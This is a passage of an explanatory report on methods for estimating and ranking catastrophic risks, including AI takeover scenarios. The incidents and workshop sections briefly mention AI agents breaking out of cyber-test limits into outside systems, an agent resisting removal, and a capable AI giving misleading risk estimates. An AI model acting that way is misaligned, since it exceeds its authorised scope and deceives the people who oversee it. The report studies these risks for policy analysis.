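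Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves an event from the third group into the second, where underwriters can assess it before it happens.

The main precedent for putting numbers on AI catastrophe scenarios comes from US terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had gone off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, spreading radioactive caesium. The programme specified the amount of explosive, the wind and the neighbourhoods affected. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack had happened in any city, but the details let insurers calculate the losses.

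For AI, an agency would write a similar story and send it to the underwriters, who would also keep revising their estimates in response to real events. The agency would combine their answers into an updated risk estimate, publish it with the story, and then begin another story. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to include decisions that could have prevented the disaster, so the results also help people choose precautions.

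They argue from their model that the writers and the underwriters should work independently. This also makes psychological sense, because detailed stories make people prone to the conjunction fallacy, and someone who did not write the story has less reason to defend it. But the underwriters still have to read the story, so separation can reduce this bias but not remove it.

Insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimated losses but not a probability, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of the process. They also knew which buildings and workers they covered, whereas an underwriter who reads a story about an AI takeover has no comparable records and may be guessing as much as the writer. Collecting more stories also doesn't show how many catastrophes remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues demonstrate the benefits of their process in a mathematical model, not in a trial with real writers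 and underwriters. A trial could begin with past disasters that participants don't know about, to test whether people using the process anticipate more of them than an ordinary panel does.

### What the 2026 workshop left open

Twenty-two experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk modelling attended the workshop, and Jackson and colleagues published the results in September 2026. Jackson's co-authors include Murray and Wisakanto, so some of the people who listed the unsolved problems also designed the methods.

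Analysts still have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk, or on how much detail to include. Extra detail may only create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Most models also describe one attack against a fixed defence, although both sides may change tactics within days. Analysts could add these changes to the model, but that would require many more estimates. They could instead rebuild simple models often, but the participants doubted the field had the resources to do so.

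Participants also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few people know both AI and a field such as biology well. Language models are cheaper, but using one to judge the danger of AI is circular, and a more capable system might have reasons to give misleading answers.

The most basic problem is that nobody can validate a model of an unprecedented catastrophe until the catastrophe happens. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all a decision-maker needs. This approach is sensible, provided the models don't rely on the same experts and benchmarks or omit the same things. Weather forecasters can also give more weight to models with better track records, but models of AI catastrophe have no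 track record.

### What incidents can and cannot inform

Real incidents are an obvious source of better estimates, but in late 2025 Murray and colleagues considered AI incident reports too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since disclosed that AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests in 2026.

These incidents bear on the first two steps of the hypothetical five-step scenario by showing that agents can go beyond the intended limits of a test and get into outside computers. With good records, investigators could also learn which safeguards failed and how long it took people to notice. To estimate a probability from the incidents, an analyst needs to know how many similar tests ended without a break-in. Three break-ins would suggest a rate of 1% if there were 300 tests, but 0.001% if there were 300,000. Agents in cyber tests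 are also told to hack something, so these tests are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they would try it in ordinary use.

Incident records have other gaps. Workshop participants worried that developers report selectively, and Jackson and colleagues note that public lists of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. As criminals and companies come to use AI routinely, it will also get harder to know what would have happened without it.

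The incidents provide much less evidence about the last three steps. A break-in that a company contains is weak evidence of whether a more capable agent could resist removal, take over a country's essential systems or cause a million deaths. If an analyst raised the first two steps to 100% and left the others at 10–50%, the overall probability would be between 0.1% and 12.5%, which is still a 125-fold range. Even this range would probably be too high, because the later estimates assumed that break-ins were rare and serious. If small break-ins are common, a typical one is less likely to end in disaster, so the analyst has to estimate the later steps again.

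## How can a ranking be tested before it is used?

Causal models, expert panels and scoring formulas can all produce a ranking from very weak evidence, and readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether its order is robust or accidental. An analyst can find out with a few tests that work with any ranking method. Most involve changing part of the analysis and checking whether the order changes.

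### Risks that are worse on every count

One risk dominates another if it is at least as bad on every criterion, including likelihood, and worse on at least one. In an invented example, officials expect a river flood to kill 300 people, cost £2 billion and cut off water for a week. They expect a chemical leak to kill 40, cost £200 million and not affect the water supply. If the flood is also more likely, it ranks above the leak whatever weights the officials give the criteria, so they can compare the two without putting a money value on a life.

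Dominance is a good first test because it ranks some pairs without any argument about values, but it rarely ranks a whole list. If the criteria were unrelated, the chance that one of two risks dominates the other would be (1/2)^(n−1) for n criteria, or 25% for three criteria and about 0.2% for ten. Real harms often occur together, which makes dominance more common, but it still will not rank a pandemic against a bloodless takeover. The result also depends on which criteria are listed. If officials add long-term pollution, the leak may be worse on that criterion, and the ranking would again depend on the weights.

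### Changing the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis can test pairs of risks in which neither dominates the other. The analyst changes an input, recalculates the ranking and looks for the value at which the two risks swap places. For example, the invented takeover moved above the pandemic at a 45% weight on institutions.

Changing inputs one at a time can miss a reversal in the ranking. Suppose risk A's expected loss is three times risk B's. Halving either A's probability or its death toll leaves A ahead, but halving both reduces its expected loss to three-quarters of B's. *An Assessment of Antimicrobial Resistant Disease Threats in Canada*, which ranks 32 drug-resistant microbes, therefore tests its ranking in two ways. The researchers first changed the weights one at a time, then asked a separate panel to set all of them afresh. The second test is more realistic because it uses values that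 a group of people actually holds.

In a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson showed how much national risk assessments can depend on analysts' choices. They compared six hypothetical risks by expected deaths, then varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the period (one year or 50), the discount rate on future value (0% or 3%) and the decision rule. The order changed in seven of eight analyses. Because the risks were hypothetical, this result doesn't show how often real national rankings would change.

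Boyd and Wilson also examined five national assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks in them. By their simple estimates, several existential risks have a higher expected loss than anything such assessments usually include, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. Sensitivity analysis can't reveal these omissions, because changing the weights doesn't add missing risks to the list.

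They accept that the probabilities of these risks are highly uncertain but reply that the same is true of many risks already on the lists. They cite Kevin Kohler's finding that Swiss analysts put the annual chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Converted to five-year probabilities, the 2015 estimate would fall in the fourth British likelihood band and the 2020 estimate in the second.

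### How often each risk takes each place

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) varies all the weights and uncertain scores at once. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) worked out which weights would make each option the preferred one, instead of following the usual procedure of asking decision-makers for their weights. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) developed the method for group decisions.

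A computer randomly draws a set of weights and a value for each uncertain score, then calculates the totals and records the order of the risks. After thousands of draws, the analyst reports how often each risk held each rank (the rank acceptability index) and how often one risk ranked above another (the pairwise winning index). If analysts know nothing about the weights, they can treat every possible set as equally likely, as *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) explains.

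The table applies this to the harm scores from the earlier MCDA example, which used an invented pandemic, cyber collapse and takeover. Only the weights vary.

| Catastrophe | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 48% | 25% | 27% |
| Cyber collapse | 24% | 60% | 16% |
| Authoritarian takeover | 28% | 16% | 56% |

The takeover ranks first slightly more often than the cyber collapse, but it also ranks last more than half the time. An average rank would not show this pattern, which occurs because the takeover's position depends heavily on the weight given to institutions.

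Officials can settle the order without agreeing on numerical weights. If they agree only that deaths deserve the largest weight, the pandemic never ranks below the other two. If they also agree that the economy deserves more weight than institutions, every remaining set of weights puts the pandemic first, cyber collapse second and takeover third.

SMAA still needs a probability distribution for the weights, as *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) makes explicit. Treating all sets of weights as equally likely isn't neutral, because a kind of harm counts for more if officials divide it into several criteria, as it does with equal weights in the Dutch method. The pandemic's 48% is a share of the possible weights, not the probability that the pandemic is really the worst of the three.

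### Typical losses and extreme losses

Uncertainty about the size of the losses can also make an order less secure than it looks. In another invented example, risk 1 has a median loss of 1,000 deaths over ten years and risk 2 has a median of 5,000. Each has a 90% interval that reaches ten times either way, so risk 1's runs from 100 to 10,000 and risk 2's from 500 to 50,000. Both losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of each logarithm, σ, is ln 10 divided by 1.645, or about 1.4. If the two losses are independent:

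P(risk 2 is larger) = Φ((ln 5,000 − ln 1,000)/√(1.4² + 1.4²)) = Φ(0.81) ≈ 79%

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Although risk 2's median is five times as high, there is about a one in five chance that risk 1 is larger. If the same experts had been too pessimistic or too optimistic about both risks, their errors would partly cancel and the order would be more certain. With a correlation of 0.8 between the logarithms of the two risks, the probability that risk 2 is larger rises to about 97%.

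Suppose the analysts become less certain about risk 1 and widen its interval to run from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so it rises steeply as the interval widens.

| Risk | Median | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 1, original | 1,000 | 100–10,000 | about 2,700 |
| Risk 1, widened | 1,000 | 10–100,000 | about 50,000 |
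| Risk 2 | 5,000 | 500–50,000 | about 13,000 |

The order by mean has reversed, while the order by median has not changed. Risk 2 is still more likely to exceed any given loss below 25,000 deaths, but risk 1 is now more likely to exceed any given loss above that. About 88% of risk 1's mean comes from the 5% chance that it kills more than 100,000 people.

The two risks have equal means when risk 1's interval extends a factor of about 42 above and below its central estimate. Few experts could say whether a factor of 30 or 60 better describes their uncertainty, so few could say which risk has the higher mean. The mean also depends on the shape of the distribution far beyond the range of any data. If risk 1 could not kill more than a million people, its mean would fall by about half.

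Boyd and Wilson recommend ranking national risks by expected loss, which would put the widened risk 1 first. Ministers who use such a ranking should know that the order depends on extreme outcomes and that greater uncertainty alone can raise a risk's rank. Ranking by the median would be worse for most catastrophes, because any event with less than a 50% chance has a median loss of zero. An analyst should give the order by expected loss and say whether typical or extreme outcomes determine it.

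### Tiers in place of ranks

When the tests can't separate two risks, as with the overlapping intervals in the MIT study, the analyst should put them in the same tier. *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024) describes a rule that can help. In its example, a dean compares students using 100,000 random sets of weights. The dean treats a preference as true or false only if the probability reaches a chosen threshold above 50%, and otherwise as unknown. Under the same rule with a 90% threshold, the order of the original risks 1 and 2 is unknown, so they share a tier.

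This rule doesn't always produce neat tiers. Suppose a third risk has a median of 25,000 deaths and the same tenfold interval. It has a 79% chance of being larger than risk 2 and a 95% chance of being larger than risk 1. Risks 1 and 3 therefore belong in different tiers, but risk 2 can't be separated from either. The analyst can mark risk 2 as borderline and publish the pairwise probabilities.

The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts drug-resistant bacteria into tiers. *The WHO Bacterial Priority Pathogens List 2024* (Sati, Carrara and colleagues, 2025) scored 24 types on eight criteria, with weights from a survey of 79 experts. Total scores ranged from 28% to 84%. The ranking did not change substantially when the researchers recalculated it with the weights of experts from different regions, professions and income groups. This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on whose weights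 they used, but it doesn't test the ratings on criteria such as preventability, which a single advisory group had settled.

Sati and colleagues put the top quarter of the list in the "critical" tier, the middle half in "high" and the bottom quarter in "medium". This method is simple, but it fixes the size of each tier in advance, so two bacteria with almost identical scores could end up in different tiers.

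### Would a second panel agree?

A ranking is repeatable if a second panel, using the same method and evidence, reaches much the same order. Even the same person sometimes answers a question differently the second time. The WHO survey repeated two questions, and only 63% of the experts answered both consistently. The final ranking was still stable, probably because averaging many answers cancelled out much of the inconsistency.

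Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, studied a system that companies use to score the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Nine months after the main survey, 59 users scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Individual ratings may be more consistent than this suggests, because each user rated only four flaws. If changing one rating was enough to count, a one in four chance of changing each rating would produce the same figure. Errors were more closely related to problematic questions in the system than to users' experience, so clearer definitions might help more than using senior experts.

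Two panels can also start with different lists. Hospitals use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists what could go wrong and scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily staff would detect it. When two teams in one English hospital trust assessed the use of the same two antibiotics, each listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' results with the trust's incident records. Neither team had listed missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. The comparison covered only 22 incidents, and hospitals record a small fraction of their errors, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of the scores. But it shows that two panels can overlook the same danger, so agreement between them does not prove that a ranking is complete.

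Other teams have agreed more closely. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, only 5% of the overall risk scores differed significantly between two groups. Teams can also disagree with good reason because their safeguards differ. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, a corrupted spreadsheet ranked first among failures at one institution but only 15th at another, which had extra checks in place. Before comparing two national panels, officials should therefore make sure both assume the same safeguards.

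### Can an outsider retrace the order?

A ranking is traceable if an outsider can follow each position back to the evidence, judgments and rules behind it. The software scoring system that Wunder and colleagues studied makes scores easy to trace. Each score comes with a short code that records the rater's answers on eight points, so two analysts who disagree about the total can see which answers differ.

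The Swiss solar storm estimate can also be traced to its source. It was changed because a mathematical analysis suggested that storms become less intense as time passes since the last event. Boyd and Wilson could therefore point to later evidence from tree rings that large storms may be more common than scientists had thought. Critics can't challenge the British register's overall impact scores in this way because the rule that produces them is unpublished.

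*Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* recommends that researchers clarify their assumptions, allow transparent debate and keep revising their models. A government could test whether its ranking is traceable by giving an outside analyst only the published documents and asking them to recalculate it. Officials would then need to publish more about any position the analyst couldn't reproduce.

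### When more precision is worth buying

Better estimates are worth paying for only if they could change a decision. As an invented example, suppose a minister can fund either backup power, which would save 60 lives, or a pandemic programme. The programme has an 80% chance of saving 20 lives and a 20% chance of saving 200, for an average of 56. Without more information, the minister should choose backup power.

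A study that revealed the pandemic programme's true effect would let the minister switch from backup power if the programme would save 200 lives. The average number of lives saved would then be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 88, which is 28 more than if the minister chose backup power now. This difference is the value of perfect information, the expected result of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved minus the expected result of the best choice now. A real study would be worth less because it might be wrong. If the pandemic programme could save at most 50 lives, even a perfect study would be worthless for this decision, because the minister would choose backup power whatever it found.

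The same reasoning shows which estimates to improve. If two risks will both get a detailed emergency plan, officials don't need to find out which is larger. If they already agree that deaths deserve the largest weight, refining the exact weights can't move the invented pandemic from first place.

### Too much for a minister?

A minister who has asked for a list of priorities may ignore tables of rank probabilities, medians and means, or choose whichever version supports a decision already made. Testing also takes time that staff may not have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, hospital units proposed 19 topics for risk assessment over six months but completed only eight assessments. Seven of the others failed because participants lacked time.

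The first problem is mostly presentation. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, a guide for assessing medicines, describes the ranked probabilities as simple to interpret, although calculating them takes more mathematical and computing knowledge. A minister doesn't need to see the calculations. Three tiers are easier to read than 87 ranks. A single sentence can explain a disputed position, for example that the takeover comes first only if institutions get nearly half the weight. The full results can go in an annex for anyone who wants to check them.

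Testing a ranking takes staff time, but some tests take much less than others. An analyst with a spreadsheet can check for dominance and find the main switching points in an afternoon. A second panel may take almost as much staff time as the first, so it makes sense to reserve it for pairs of risks whose order would change the decision. If those risks still end up in the same tier, the minister has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which programme costs less or also protects against something else.
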